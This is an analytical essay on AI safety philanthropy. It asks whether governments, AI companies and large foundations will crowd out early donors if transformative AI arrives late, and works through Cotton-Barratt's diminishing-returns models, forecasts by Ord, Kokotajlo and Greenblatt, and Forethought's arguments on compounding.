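# Will Governments, AI Companies and Large Foundations Crowd Out Early AI Safety Donors if Transformative AI Comes Late?

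## The donor's question and the ideas it rests on

AI safety is the effort to prevent catastrophic harm from advanced artificial intelligence. It includes research on making AI systems follow their developers' intentions, tests for dangerous abilities, and work on law and policy. A few private donors paid for most of the early work, before governments and AI companies spent much on it. How much such donors can still achieve depends in part on when transformative AI arrives. Transformative AI is AI capable enough to change civilisation. For example, it could double the rate of technological progress, or it could take over from humanity if it were misaligned, meaning that it pursued goals its developers did not intend.

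Suppose a donor has $1 million for AI safety and does not know whether transformative AI is two, ten or twenty years away. If it is two years away, new funders have little time to enter the field. Twenty years would give governments, science funders, AI companies and big foundations time to start funding AI safety, and their budgets could far exceed anything the early donors gave. The donor's million might then add almost nothing. It might also do more good than it would if transformative AI came in two years, if it pays for people and organisations that later funders need. Below, a short-timeline world is one in which transformative AI arrives within about three years, and a long-timeline world is one in which it arrives after roughly 2035.

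### What one more dollar buys

The marginal value of a donation is the good that one more dollar does, given what others spend. Funders tend to support the best projects first, so later money goes to weaker ones. As a result, marginal value usually falls as a field's budget grows, which economists call diminishing returns.

Suppose, using invented figures, that before transformative AI arrives all funders together spend $100 million on safety in a short-timeline world and $1 billion in a long-timeline world. The donor's $1 million raises the total by 1% in the short-timeline world and by 0.1% in the long-timeline world. A problem's neglectedness is how few resources it receives relative to its size. *Most problems fall within a 100x tractability range (under certain assumptions)*, an essay on comparing causes, measures neglectedness as the percentage by which an extra dollar increases a problem's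 resources. By that measure, safety is ten times as neglected in the short-timeline world. The resource ratio is the long-timeline total divided by the short-timeline total, which is ten in this example.

Crowding is a fall in the marginal value of a donor's money because others fund the same work. It differs from crowding out, where one funder's spending causes another to give less, and from crowding in, where it causes another to give more. A government grant to a safety laboratory can crowd a donor's money even if the donor keeps giving as before.

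A donor also needs to estimate how likely each world is. Forethought's *Short Timelines Aren't Obviously Higher-Leverage* (2026), a research note on the same choice, distinguishes the probability of a timeline from "leverage", its term for the expected impact of a strategy if that timeline turns out to be true. For example, someone who gives the short-timeline world a 10% chance and the long-timeline world 90% should still aim at the short one if a dollar does more than nine times as much good there.

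### Problems of unknown difficulty

A tenfold difference in percentages does not necessarily mean a tenfold difference in good done. People usually relate the two using a model by Owen Cotton-Barratt, then a researcher at the University of Oxford's Future of Humanity Institute. He assumes that each problem has a fixed difficulty, which is the amount of spending needed to solve it, and that spending less achieves nothing. Nobody knows what that amount is, and for some problems, such as building an economical fusion reactor or writing down a concrete description of human values, people don't even know its order of magnitude. His rough test for such ignorance is that one should assign no more than about a 30% probability to the difficulty falling within any given tenfold range.

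The simplest way to express that ignorance is to spread belief evenly over a logarithmic scale. Say that solving the safety problem could cost as little as $10 million or as much as $100 billion. Those limits span four factors of ten, and each gets a quarter of the probability: the threshold is as likely to lie between $10 million and $100 million as between $10 billion and $100 billion. If *a* is the lower limit, *b* the upper limit and *x* the total spent, then

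chance of success = ln(*x*/*a*) / ln(*b*/*a*).

A total of $100 million gives a 25% chance and $1 billion gives 50%. Every doubling adds about 7.5 percentage points, whether from $100 million to $200 million or from $1 billion to $2 billion. The value of one more unit is the slope of this curve, 1/(*x* ln(*b*/*a*)), which is proportional to 1/*x* because the limits *a* and *b* are fixed. The donor's $1 million therefore adds about 0.11 percentage points in the $100 million world and about 0.011 in the $1 billion world.

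*Allocating risk mitigation across time* (Cotton-Barratt, 2015) applied this to risks with a deadline, where *x* is everything that people will spend before they need the solution, not just the amount spent so far. In a world that will spend $1 billion by 2040, a dollar given in 2026 is thus one of a billion, and it is worth more than a later dollar only if it can do something that later money cannot, such as train the people whom later funders will employ.

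The result does not depend on the exact shape of the curve. Cotton-Barratt shows that a Pareto distribution, another standard way to express near-total ignorance, also makes the next unit worth a constant divided by *x*. Learning that the money spent so far has not solved the problem raises the value of further units by the same factor in both worlds, so the comparison between them does not change. In a companion essay, Cotton-Barratt extended the reasoning from one problem to a field of related problems, which is closer to what AI safety is.

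The 1/*x* rule is a starting point for someone who knows very little, and it fails where people know something about the cost. If part of a task is predictable and expensive, the first dollars add almost no chance of success. For example, increasing a budget from $1 million to $2 million would not come close to supplying billions of people with a vaccine for a new pandemic, but increasing it from $100 billion to $200 billion might make that possible. If safety has a large fixed cost of this kind, small early sums are worth less than 1/*x* implies, unless they attract the larger sums. The rule also fails at large budgets when there is a known but slow and costly method, because success becomes nearly certain once the budget covers it.

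### Three meanings of "slow"

People who expect AI to arrive slowly may mean that the transition is many years away, or that the transition itself will take years rather than months once AI systems take over AI research. Others may mean only that progress from today will be slow, with no view about how it ends.

One could consistently expect a late and abrupt transition to transformative AI, or an early and gradual one. Davidson (2026), in *Updates from METR report*, distinguishes the claim that AI will soon automate AI research from the claim that progress will then speed up until it produces superintelligence, which he calls an intelligence explosion. Recent evidence moved him strongly towards the first claim but only moderately towards the second.

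Larger spenders are most likely to come in if "late" means more years before the transition, because legislatures, science agencies and new foundations need years to set up programmes and spend through them. A gradual transition could also bring them in, because governments would have a period in which they could see powerful AI and its failures, though they would have to move money quickly to use it. Slower progress from today also adds years, but it gives institutions less reason to worry and leaves AI companies and their owners with less to give. The philosopher Toby Ord warns that if many years pass without dramatic effects, the public may come to regard warnings about AI risk as discredited.

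The cause of a delay also matters. Mowshowitz (2026), in *Quickly, There's No Time*, points out that companies or governments might act together to slow or pause development, which would lengthen timelines. Governments that had imposed a pause would already be taking safety seriously, but they might not be if progress had stalled for technical reasons. Safety budgets could therefore be very different in the two cases, even if transformative AI arrived on the same date.

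### How wide the forecasts are

Ord argued earlier in 2026 that lasting disagreement among experts should lead most people to hold "broad timelines", a probability distribution spread over decades. His own median for transformative AI is 2038. He gives it a 10% chance of arriving within 3 years, about a 20% chance of arriving within 5, and a 10% chance of taking more than 100. More than half of his probability falls in the long-timeline world.

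Ord also summarised the forecast of Daniel Kokotajlo, one of the best-known advocates of short timelines, who leads the forecasting group AI Futures Project and was lead author of the scenario *AI 2027*. Kokotajlo was forecasting AI at least as good as top human experts at virtually all cognitive tasks. His single most likely year was 2028, though he gave only a 27% chance that such AI would exist by then. His median was 2030, and his 80% interval ran from 2027 to some point after 2050. He put 28% on the current American presidential term, 35% on the next, 13% on the one after that and 24% on dates after January 2037, when that third term ends.

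His group's dates have moved a good deal this year. In April, *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (Kokotajlo, Lifland and Halstead, 2026) reported that Kokotajlo's median date for an AI that could replace a company's software engineers had moved from late 2029 to mid-2028. In August, *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update* (Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead, 2026) described the group's forecasts as only slightly shorter. On 5 November METR, a nonprofit that measures AI capabilities, published the results of an 11-week investigation inside the AI company Anthropic. It estimated that progress there was running at about twice its historical rate, mostly because of AI. Five days later, *Q3.5 Timelines Update* (Lifland, Halstead and colleagues, including Kokotajlo, 2026) forecast that an AI able to replace all of a company's human researchers would probably arrive in 2027, barring a deliberate slowdown. It gave a 35%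 to 65% chance that AI would outperform top human experts at virtually all tasks before 2028.

Cotra (2026), in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*, noted that a naive extrapolation from METR's findings implies superintelligence within a year. Others who take the risk seriously are more cautious. Mowshowitz puts the chance of an automated researcher in 2027 at somewhat below 50%. Naam, in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, disputes the trend itself. He cites internal data from OpenAI and Google showing that, on real research work, the tasks AI can reliably complete are much shorter than the forecasts assume. The OpenAI data also show the length of these tasks growing far more slowly than the forecasts assume.

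The November shift deserves weight, but much of it rests on one report about one company. Mother Jones' *The AI safety community is increasingly freaked out. Should they be?* (2026) says that Anthropic redacted the most important evidence, so outsiders cannot check it. Forecasters who moved this far in three months could also move back. The new forecasts give the donor reason to think short timelines are more likely, but they do not change what the money would achieve if timelines are long.

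### Who the early donors were

An early safety donor is a person or foundation that funded work on catastrophic AI risk before governments and companies spent much on it, or that is funding it now ahead of larger spenders. *An overview of the AI safety funding situation* gives totals for the four main funders of the period up to 2022, although some figures include later years.

| Funder | Main source of its money | Grants for AI safety | Median grant |
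|---|---|---|---|
| Open Philanthropy | Facebook co-founder Dustin Moskovitz | about $336 million since 2017 | $257,000 |
| Survival and Flourishing Fund | Skype co-founder Jaan Tallinn | about $53 million since 2019 | $100,000 |
| FTX Future Fund | the cryptocurrency exchange FTX | about $32 million, February to August 2022 | – |
| Long-Term Future Fund | individual donors and Open Philanthropy | about $10 million since 2017 | $25,000 |

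The full totals add up to about $430 million. Subtracting the overview's estimates for 2023 and 2024 leaves about $270 million, so the sum to the end of 2022 is somewhere between the two. Annual spending was very low at first. The Centre for Effective Altruism, a charity, estimated that the whole field spent about $9 million in 2017. Open Philanthropy's yearly AI grants then rose by about $9 million a year, according to the trend fitted in *Open Philanthropy's AI grants* (Grilo, 2022), though individual years differed widely from that trend.

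Single grants could be large by the field's standards. Open Philanthropy's *Funding for AI Alignment Projects Working With Deep Learning Systems* (2022) describes about $14.5 million that the foundation recommended in April 2022 for research on aligning deep learning systems. Its *Center for AI Safety — General Support (2022)* (2022) records a further $5.16 million recommended that November for the nonprofit Center for AI Safety. The foundation renamed itself Coefficient Giving in 2025, according to its *2025 Letter from the CEO* (2026).

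*A genealogy of AI safety*, a study of grants and publications, calls the field before about 2023 a "one-donor field". The table overstates the number of independent funders, since Open Philanthropy supplied about 40% of the Long-Term Future Fund's money in 2022. The FTX Future Fund lasted nine months, until FTX went bankrupt in November 2022, and many recipients of its later grants had to return the money.

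### Where the two sides disagree

Some people argue that if transformative AI comes late, larger spenders will fund so much safety work that an early donor's dollar will add little, so that dollar matters most if transformative AI comes soon. Others argue that the extra years let early donations build organisations, research fields and expertise that grow over time, and that larger spenders may arrive late, withdraw or fund something else.

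The answer depends heavily on whether the larger spenders come at all. Some people expect them to come after a warning shot, a visible AI failure or harm, short of catastrophe, that alerts institutions to larger risks. Their start date matters too, because the 1/*x* rule counts everything spent before the deadline. If transformative AI arrives at the start of 2040, a government that spends $200 million a year adds $2.4 billion to the total if it starts in 2028, but only $400 million if it starts in 2038. A government that starts in 2028 may also stop early, for example in 2031. Late money may exceed the field's absorptive capacity, the amount it can spend well in a given period, which depends on how many trained people and working organisations already exist.

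Finally, larger spenders crowd out a donor only to the extent that they fund the same work. Cotton-Barratt's 2015 model counts resources by their relevance to the problem rather than by their label. If only a tenth of the $1 billion in the hypothetical long-timeline world funds work relevant to catastrophic risk, the relevant total is $100 million, and the donor's $1 million is worth as much there as in the short-timeline world.

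## The argument that long-timeline worlds will be crowded

Cotton-Barratt argued in 2015 that many people will be able to work on reducing a risk that arrives late, but only those already working on it can reduce one that arrives early. Donors may therefore have reason to give more to work on early arrival than its probability alone would justify.

### Cotton-Barratt's first model

Cotton-Barratt turned this into a formula by splitting the future into two cases. In the "soon" case, *S*, roughly human-level AI arrives between 2015 and 2035. In the "later" case, *L*, it arrives between 2035 and 2085. He based the 2035 cut-off on his impression of where strategies diverge, and a different date would not change the model's structure.

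An extra unit of work aimed at one case is worth the probability *p* of facing that case, multiplied by the chance *m* that the extra unit solves the problem:

v(*S*) = p(*S*) × m(*S*), and v(*L*) = p(*L*) × m(*L*).

Nobody can estimate *m* directly, so he used the 1/*x* rule, writing *r* for the total of relevant work before the deadline. He then multiplied by *n*, which measures how useful work done today is compared with work done just before AI arrives. That gives

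m(*S*) = *k* × n(*S*)/r(*S*), and m(*L*) = *k* × n(*L*)/r(*L*).

The constant *k* depends on how many orders of magnitude the problem's difficulty might span. Cotton-Barratt took it to be the same in both cases. Even if the difficulty of one problem spanned six orders of magnitude and the other only three, the answer would change by no more than a factor of two. Dividing one value by the other removes *k*:

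v(*S*)/v(*L*) = p(*S*)/p(*L*) × n(*S*)/n(*L*) × r(*L*)/r(*S*).

The last ratio, with the later case as the numerator, is the resource ratio. Cotton-Barratt asked a few researchers at the Future of Humanity Institute to guess the three ratios.

| Ratio | What it compares | Estimates | Median |
|---|---|---|---|
| p(*S*)/p(*L*) | how likely each case is | eight, from 0.17 to 1.7 | 0.22 |
| n(*S*)/n(*L*) | how well today's work fits each case | 0.5, 1, 1.5, 2, 3 | 1.5 |
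| r(*L*)/r(*S*) | total work each case will receive | 1.4, 5, 10, 20, 30 | 10 |

The medians multiply to 3.3, so extra work on the soon case was worth about three times as much as extra work on the later case, even though the later case was four to five times as likely.

That result depends heavily on the resource ratio. With the other two medians fixed, work on the soon case is more valuable only if the ratio is above about 3. The lowest estimate, 1.4, makes work on the later case about twice as valuable, and the highest, 30, makes work on the soon case about ten times as valuable. Cotton-Barratt acknowledged that switching from one person's estimates to another's might reverse the conclusion, and he called the model's support for soon-focused work weak. He was more confident that work on one case isn't several orders of magnitude more valuable than work on the other, so an unusually good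 project for either case can be better than a typical project for the other.

The probabilities have changed since 2015. On Ord's forecast, the short-timeline world is a little less than a fifth as likely as the long one, so the other two ratios must multiply to more than five for short-timeline work to be the better choice. Someone who accepts the AI Futures Project's November forecast probably thinks the short-timeline world is at least as likely as the long one, so almost any resource ratio above one is enough for them to favor short-timeline work.

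### How much of the ratio comes from newcomers

The resource ratio could be high even without new funders. Cotton-Barratt expected more work to go into the later case because there would be more years to do it in and the world would be richer, and perhaps also because more people would pay attention. Only the last reason involves governments or companies taking up the problem.

An example with invented figures separates the effect of time from the effect of growth. Suppose all funders together spend a constant $1 billion a year on safety. They spend $2 billion if AI arrives in two years and $10 billion if it arrives in ten, so the resource ratio is 5 even though no new funders have joined. If spending instead starts at $1 billion and grows by 25% a year, the totals are $2.25 billion over two years and about $33.25 billion over ten. The ratio is then about 15, roughly three times the ratio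 without growth.

| Annual growth in spending | Two-year total | Ten-year total | Resource ratio | Part due to growth |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | $2.00bn | $10.0bn | 5 | × 1 |
| 10% | $2.10bn | $15.9bn | 7.6 | × 1.5 |
| 25% | $2.25bn | $33.25bn | 15 | × 3 |
| 50% | $2.50bn | $113bn | 45 | × 9 |

Even the factor of 3 may overstate what newcomers contribute. Forethought estimates that the effective altruism community, the movement behind much early safety funding, has grown by 10% to 25% a year, and such growth could continue without any new government programmes. If larger spenders entered on a big scale, the last row of the table would be a better guide.

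Even if governments never act, the ratio is still 5, because others have more years to give in the long-timeline world. Given Ord's probabilities, and if today's work is equally useful in both worlds, a ratio of 5 makes the two worlds about equally good targets. At a ratio of 15, a dollar aimed at the short-timeline world does nearly three times as much good as one aimed at the long-timeline world. For a donor with forecasts like Ord's, the choice therefore depends on whether new money arrives.

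Growth also concentrates spending in the later years. In the 25% case, funders spend more than half of the ten-year total in the last three years. If the field cannot absorb money that fast, the useful total is smaller than the total in the table, and later funding crowds out early donations less.

### Greenblatt on leverage

Ryan Greenblatt, a researcher at the AI safety nonprofit Redwood Research, made a newer version of the argument in 2026, in reply to Ord's case for broad timelines. He agreed that most people should spread their forecasts over many years, but thought they should still focus on short timelines, where their work has more leverage. Trevor Levin summarized Greenblatt's reasons as neglectedness and tractability in *Timelines to what?*, a post in Coefficient Giving's newsletter, Multiplier.

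The neglectedness reason is the one that involves larger spenders. With more time, many more people will probably turn to the problem, including world leaders. Existing work will also have longer to produce results, so the situation should become less urgent as people find technical and political solutions. Both effects reduce what a further dollar can do, but the second could happen even if the field never grew, because part of the problem would already be solved when later money came.

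Greenblatt's other reasons to focus on short timelines would hold even if no larger spender ever took an interest. If AI comes soon, people probably know which companies and countries will build it, which techniques they will use and which politicians will be in office, so they can aim their work more precisely. They may also work better on a problem that is immediate and concrete. Greenblatt also thinks that short timelines are more dangerous, and that most kinds of safety work achieve more where the danger is greater. In Cotton-Barratt's model, the ratio n(*S*)/n(*L*) covers better aim, but no term covers the level of danger.

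Greenblatt also thinks short timelines are fairly likely. In Redwood Research's *AIs can now often do massive easy-to-verify SWE tasks*, he raised his estimate of the chance that AI will fully automate AI research and development by the end of 2028 from about 15% to a little below 30%. He should weight the earliest years by their probability times their leverage, so that change alone nearly doubles their weight.

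His advice is mainly about where people should work. It applies to donations only if a donor can turn extra money into useful work within two or three years, for example by hiring researchers who already have the skills.

### Levin's leverage-weighted distribution

To quantify the idea, Levin started with when people will make the most important decisions about AI, rather than when AI will cross some threshold. Greenblatt had told him that he would place roughly 15% of this "decision importance" before 2029, 25% in 2029–2032, 20% in 2033–2036 and 40% after 2036. The 40% is not the probability of a long-timeline world, because transformative AI could arrive in 2031 and people could still face some of the most important decisions in the 2040s.

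Levin then multiplied each share by a guess at how much a given effort achieves in that period. He used 3 for the years before 2029, 1 for the two middle periods and 1/3 for the years after 2036. Dividing each product by their sum, about 103, gives the weighted shares. The last column of the table repeats the calculation with 1 instead of 1/3, so that effort after 2036 counts as much as effort in 2029–2036.

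| Period | Decision importance | Levin's multiplier | Product | Weighted share | Share if the last multiplier is 1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before 2029 | 15% | 3 | 45 | 44% | 35% |
| 2029–2032 | 25% | 1 | 25 | 24% | 19% |
| 2033–2036 | 20% | 1 | 20 | 19% | 15% |
| After 2036 | 40% | 1/3 | 13.3 | 13% | 31% |

Levin warned that the multipliers might well be "totally wrong". He took them from the median answers to a slightly different question in an internal survey Coefficient Giving ran in 2024. He added that the arguments for more extreme multipliers seemed about as good as those for milder ones.

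Changing the last multiplier from 1/3 to 1 raises the share of the years after 2036 from 13% to 31%, which moves them from the least important period to the second most important. The years before 2029 rank first in both versions because of their multiplier of 3. Expected crowding after 2036 therefore affects how far a donor can ignore those years more than it affects which period ranks first.

Levin's example shows the same thing. He imagines someone who could take a master's degree in public policy in 2027 and 2028, which would make them 40% more effective each year until the end of 2036 and have no effect after that. Without the leverage weights, working straight away covers 60% of decision importance. Taking the degree first covers 45%, but at 1.4 times the effectiveness this is equivalent to 63%, so the degree is slightly better. With the weights, the figures are about 87% for working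 straight away and 61% for taking the degree first, so the degree is clearly worse. The multiplier for the years after 2036 doesn't contribute to this reversal, because the degree has no effect in those years. The same calculation applies to a donor choosing between funding immediate research and funding two years of training for new researchers, if the training has similar effects.

Newcomers also explain little of the size of his multipliers. The multipliers make effort before 2029 nine times as valuable as effort after 2036, but part of that comes from better targeting. If better targeting is worth a factor of 1.5, as in Cotton-Barratt's median, a factor of 6 remains. Even if annual spending stayed flat, ten years of it would total five times as much as two years, which leaves a factor of 1.2 for newcomers and anything else.

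### How far others agree

Delaney's *What timelines to act on* (2026) also gives neglectedness as its first reason for acting on short timelines. He argues that fewer people will get the chance to work on safety if AI comes soon. He also argues that the world is not taking an early arrival seriously, which gives unusual influence to the people who are. This second claim would weaken if governments now began preparing for an early arrival, however much they spent in the 2030s.

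Delaney weighs these reasons against several that favour longer timelines and finds the case for shorter ones only a bit stronger. He suggests acting on roughly the 30th percentile of one's forecast, the date by which one thinks there is a 30% chance that AI will have arrived. Levin's figures point to a similar tilt, although his distribution covers decisions rather than arrival dates. The midpoint of his weighted distribution falls at about the 22nd percentile of the unweighted one, or at the 35th if the last multiplier is 1.

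Ord's agreement is especially notable because he is best known in this debate for defending projects that take many years to have an effect. In Forethought's *Broad Timelines* (2026), he considers a book that needs about five years to have an effect. On his forecast, the risk that transformative AI arrives first reduces the book's expected value by only 20%. He then concedes that AI safety and governance are probably more neglected now than they will be later, which multiplies the value of direct work done now. In some cases, this matters more than the risk of finishing too late. By Ord's account, then, a donor who discounts a long project only for that risk discounts it too little.

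Ord repeated the point in an interview recorded in July, Wiblin's *Toby Ord on where AGI timelines go wrong* (2026). He agreed that work aimed at short timelines is more neglected and more concrete, and that it targets the period when society is least prepared, but he rejected the advice to work only on projects that pay off within a year or two. He guesses that if someone's best option before considering AI timelines takes five to ten years to pay off, it will still be their best option about half the time after they account for timelines. Ord and Greenblatt thus agree on the direction of the adjustment but disagree about its size.

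### How well the argument holds up

The resource ratio is a guess, and averaging the possible totals overstates it. Suppose the short-timeline world will spend $1 billion, while the long-timeline world has a 50% chance of spending $2 billion, if larger spenders stay away, and a 50% chance of spending $50 billion, if they come. The average long-timeline total is $26 billion, which suggests that a dollar is worth 1/26 as much as in the short-timeline world. But under the 1/*x* rule, a dollar is worth half as much if larger spenders stay away and a fiftieth as much if they come. Those values average 0.26, so the effective ratio is only about 4. Cotton-Barratt noted that his model requires averaging 1/*r* rather than *r*.

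The difference remains large even if the donor is nearly sure that governments will act. With a 90% chance that they do, the average total is about $45 billion, but the effective ratio is about 15. Almost three quarters of the dollar's value then comes from the 10% chance that they don't. Proponents of the crowding argument therefore need to show that the chance of larger spenders staying away is very small, not just that they will probably come.

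The result also depends on the assumed shape of the returns. If the chance of success rose with the square root of spending instead of its logarithm, a tenfold difference in resources would reduce the value of a dollar by a factor of only about 3.2. Cotton-Barratt's medians would then give 1.04 instead of 3.3, which is nearly a tie.

Another uncertainty is how quickly safety work goes out of date. Suppose that work loses a fifth of its relevance each year until AI arrives, and that funders spend a flat $1 billion a year. The relevant total is then about $4.5 billion in the ten-year world and $1.8 billion in the two-year world, so the resource ratio falls from 5 to 2.5. The lower ratio alone would weaken the argument, but the early donor's own work ages too. Research funded in the first year keeps 80% of its relevance after one year and only 13% after nine. With both effects included, a dollar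 spent in the first year does about 15 times as much in the two-year world as in the ten-year world, compared with 5 times if work never aged. Research tied closely to today's AI systems is the most exposed to this loss. A donor could avoid it by saving the money for later, but the savings would do nothing if AI came in two years.

The argument also depends on where current effort is going. In 2015 Cotton-Barratt suspected that people were neglecting the possibility that AI would arrive soon, partly because few want to spend twenty years on something that will probably look like a waste of time afterwards. Ord now thinks that AI safety professionals already hedge strongly against early arrival, and may even be betting on it. Multiplier also expresses doubt that the field's current allocation is far from the one its leverage weights imply. If much of today's effort already targets the next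 few years, the relevant total in the short-timeline world is larger than overall budgets suggest, and the resource ratio is lower.

Levin has himself questioned the use of neglectedness as a guide. In *tlevin's Quick takes* (2025), he suggested looking directly at existing projects and asking whether one could improve them, instead of treating oneself as one more input with diminishing returns. He added that the presence of other people is some evidence that a problem can be solved. Michael Dickens replied that he still considered neglectedness a strong heuristic. Levin's point matters for donors because a small grant could improve how a large government programme spends its money, and would be worth more because the programme exists. But the donor would have to find such an opportunity, and the 1/*x* rule describes the ordinary case where they do not.

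The first model also assumes that a donor's money has no effect on what others spend. Cotton-Barratt called this assumption "particularly questionable", and the later case came out ahead in his second model, which assumes the opposite. At his medians, the soon case's 3.3-fold advantage disappears if each dollar aimed at the later case brings in about $2.30 of additional relevant spending, or somewhat less if the later money is better aimed. Donations could also reduce what others spend. If a government cut its own programme by 50 cents for every dollar that private donors gave, each donated dollar would add only 50 cents to the total, and the soon case's advantage would double.

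## The argument that more time raises the value of early money

If transformative AI comes late, an early donation has more years to grow, even though other funders also have more years to spend. Money can earn a return, and a trained researcher can train others. If a dollar given in 2026 becomes ten dollars' worth of work by 2040, it keeps its value even if the field has grown tenfold.

### Forethought's case for funders

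Forethought makes this case in its January 2026 note on leverage, which compares three dates by which AI might fully automate AI research and development: the end of 2027, 2035 and 2045. Forethought accepts the premise of the crowding argument. If automation comes late, governments and philanthropists will have more time to notice the risk of an AI takeover and raise their spending, so the world is more likely to deal with the risk without help from today's donors. Forethought still concludes that funders who want to prevent a takeover should concentrate on dates near 2035. It favours earlier dates only for researchers and policymakers who already know the field and can start at once.

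One reason is that early money and work can compound. Donors can invest money or spend it on fundraising, researchers can mentor new researchers, and past findings can guide later work. The community might also die out or drift away from its values, and the authors would subtract this risk from its growth rate.

Short timelines also limit funders in a way that they don't limit researchers. The authors doubt that anyone could find good uses for tens of billions of dollars when there is so little time to start organisations and train people.

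The last reason is that money may eventually buy AI labour. If automation comes later, the argument goes, AI will probably improve more slowly afterwards. Donors would then have longer to pay for human-level AI researchers that remain under human control. They could add as many as they could afford, all equally skilled, without recruiting anyone.

Forethought adds that preventing a takeover is worth more if the future that follows is better. Two authors separately estimated the value of that future as a product of four probabilities. Each cell below gives one author's figure, then the other's.

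| Probability of | 2027 | 2035 | 2045 |
|---|---|---|---|
| avoiding extreme concentration of power | 76%, 80.1% | 80%, 86.5% | 75%, 80.1% |
| avoiding other catastrophes | 97%, 98.5% | 96%, 97% | 95%, 95.5% |
| empowering people with good enough values | 57%, 16% | 65%, 19.5% | 55%, 13.7% |
| avoiding failures of reflection or bargaining | 50%, 34.5% | 55%, 41.6% | 40%, 40.1% |
| Product, as Forethought gives it | 0.21, 0.044 | 0.27, 0.068 | 0.14, 0.043 |

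Dividing the 2035 products by the 2027 products gives 1.29 and 1.54. A future without AI takeover is therefore worth 29% more on 2035 timelines by one author's figures and 54% more by the other's. The 2045 future comes out well below the 2035 one, mainly because the authors expect authoritarian governments to have more influence by then. (The first author's 2045 figures actually multiply to 0.157, which narrows that gap a little.)

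The authors say they have little confidence in any of this. They call the note rough and several of the probabilities "illegible guesses". They had expected longer timelines to look best, and they say a slightly different model, or the same exercise on another day, could easily have put 2027 ahead.

Even if the estimates are right, they are too small to settle the donor's question. With flat annual spending, a dollar is worth five times as much if transformative AI is two years away as it is if transformative AI is ten years away, and dividing by 1.54 still leaves a factor of more than three. Forethought's advice to funders therefore rests on growth and on the limits to useful spending, but the note does not estimate how much either would change the risk reduction per dollar.

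The advice also does not apply to every late date. By 2045, the authors expect the safety community to be richer but possibly short of good opportunities, because the field may be crowded or the leading projects may have moved to China. They tentatively recommend 2045 only for work on improving the future if there is no takeover, such as preventing coups that use AI.

### Early work that makes the field grow

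Cotton-Barratt's first model assumes that a donation has no effect on what others do later. His second, at the opposite extreme, assumes that existing work is what attracts further work. The total therefore grows exponentially, and raising it by 1% today leaves it 1% higher at every later date.

Write *h* for all the work that people have done on a problem so far. One more unit raises that stock by a fraction 1/*h*, and by assumption it raises the total at the deadline by the same fraction. Under logarithmic returns, only the percentage change in the total matters. The unit is therefore worth the same whether the deadline is five years away or fifty, and the resource ratio drops out:

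v(*S*)/v(*L*) = p(*S*)/p(*L*) × h(*L*)/h(*S*).

Five estimates from the Future of Humanity Institute put the amount of past work on the later case at 1, 1.5, 3, 6.5 and 10 times the amount on the soon case. Multiplying the medians gives 0.22 × 3 = 0.66, so work on the later case is about one and a half times as valuable as work on the soon case.

Cotton-Barratt thought these assumptions were probably unrealistic, and that they favoured the later case. Outside events can make a field grow, and growth eventually levels off. He expected the truth to lie between his two models. He also concluded that work on the later case is useful mainly because it attracts more work, and that people should choose projects accordingly. The second model gives little reason to fund a grant that produces one technical result and no new researchers.

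Very early donations are also worth more in the model. When a field's total past work is worth $10 million, another $1 million adds 10%. By the end of 2022, the four main safety funders alone had granted at least $270 million, and $1 million adds less than 0.4% to that.

### Whether to save or spend

A donor can also get growth by investing. Under logarithmic returns, a dollar that earns an annual return *i* for *T* years, and is spent just before transformative AI arrives, has a value proportional to

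(1 + i)^T / R(T),

where R(*T*) is everything that all funders will have spent by then.

In the earlier example of a field whose spending starts at $1 billion a year and grows by 25% a year, a dollar that doesn't grow is about 15 times as valuable in the two-year world as in the ten-year world. A 7% annual return multiplies the dollar by 1.14 over two years and by 1.97 over ten, which reduces the advantage to about 8.6 times. A 25% return multiplies it by 1.56 over two years and by 9.3 over ten, which reduces the advantage to about 2.5 times.

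The formula also covers a donation that enlarges the field, with *i* as the annual growth of the work it starts.

| Annual growth of the donor's dollar | Advantage of the two-year world, counting future spending only | Advantage if past work also counts |
|---|---|---|
| 0% | 14.8 | 6.0 |
| 7% | 8.6 | 3.5 |
| 15% | 4.8 | 1.9 |
| 25% | 2.5 | 1.0 |
| 40% | 1.0 | 0.4 |

The last column assumes that the field has always grown by 25% a year, which implies $4 billion of past work. Cotton-Barratt's totals include past work, so this column is closer to his models. A dollar that grows as fast as the field is equally valuable in both worlds, as in his second model.

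These figures leave out how likely each world is. On Ord's forecast, the long-timeline world is more than five times as likely as the short one, so it is the better target whenever the short one's advantage is less than fivefold. A return of 7% a year is enough to bring the advantage below that level if past work stays relevant, but the dollar has to grow by about 15% a year if it doesn't.

Whether to save or spend is a separate question. If the donor knew the deadline, crowding would not affect the choice, because R(*T*) would be the same either way. Saving would be better whenever the investment return exceeded the growth that immediate spending would start.

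Uncertainty about when transformative AI will arrive makes saving riskier, because savings do nothing if it arrives before the donor can use them. Suppose it has a 10% chance of arriving in two years and a 50% chance of arriving in ten, and ignore other dates. A dollar spent today counts in both cases but doesn't grow, while a saved dollar counts only in the ten-year case. If only future spending counts, saving is better only at returns above about 15% a year. Shares in AI companies might earn that, but Forethought expects today's leading companies to be the best investment when timelines are short, which is when the donor has the least time to spend the gains.

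AI labour would strengthen the case for saving and weaken the case for funding research early. Suppose that in the tenth year every funder's dollar buys ten times as much research as before. The relevant ten-year total rises from $33 billion to about $100 billion. A dollar saved at 7% until that year becomes about 3.3 times as valuable as it would otherwise be. Research bought today loses two thirds of its value, because it becomes a smaller share of the total. The saver gains no advantage over governments and companies that spend in the same year, because they can hire the same AI researchers.

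### If success needs a critical mass

Under logarithmic returns, more spending by others always lowers the value of a donor's dollar. An S-shaped success curve can reverse this. Here the chance of success stays near zero while total effort is small, climbs steeply around a threshold, and then levels off near 100%. The standard formula is

chance of success = 1 / (1 + e^(−l(x − x₀))),

where *x*₀ is the total that gives an even chance and *l* sets how steep the climb is. If *P* is the chance of success, the value of one more unit is *l* × *P* × (1 − *P*), which is highest when *P* is 50%. Until the total reaches *x*₀, each dollar that a government adds raises the value of the donor's next one.

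The table uses an invented threshold of $10 billion and a steepness of 0.5 per billion. The last column applies the logarithmic curve with limits of $10 million and $100 billion.

| Total spending | Chance of success on the S-curve | Percentage points added by another $10 million | The same on the logarithmic curve |
|---|---|---|---|
| $2bn | 1.8% | 0.009 | 0.054 |
| $5bn | 7.6% | 0.035 | 0.022 |
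| $10bn | 50% | 0.125 | 0.011 |
| $15bn | 92% | 0.035 | 0.007 |
| $20bn | 99% | 0.003 | 0.005 |

On this S-curve, a dollar does about 14 times as much good in the $10 billion world as in the $2 billion world, but on the logarithmic curve it does only a fifth as much. Beyond the threshold, the value of a dollar falls faster on the S-curve than on the logarithmic curve, and by $20 billion it is lower.

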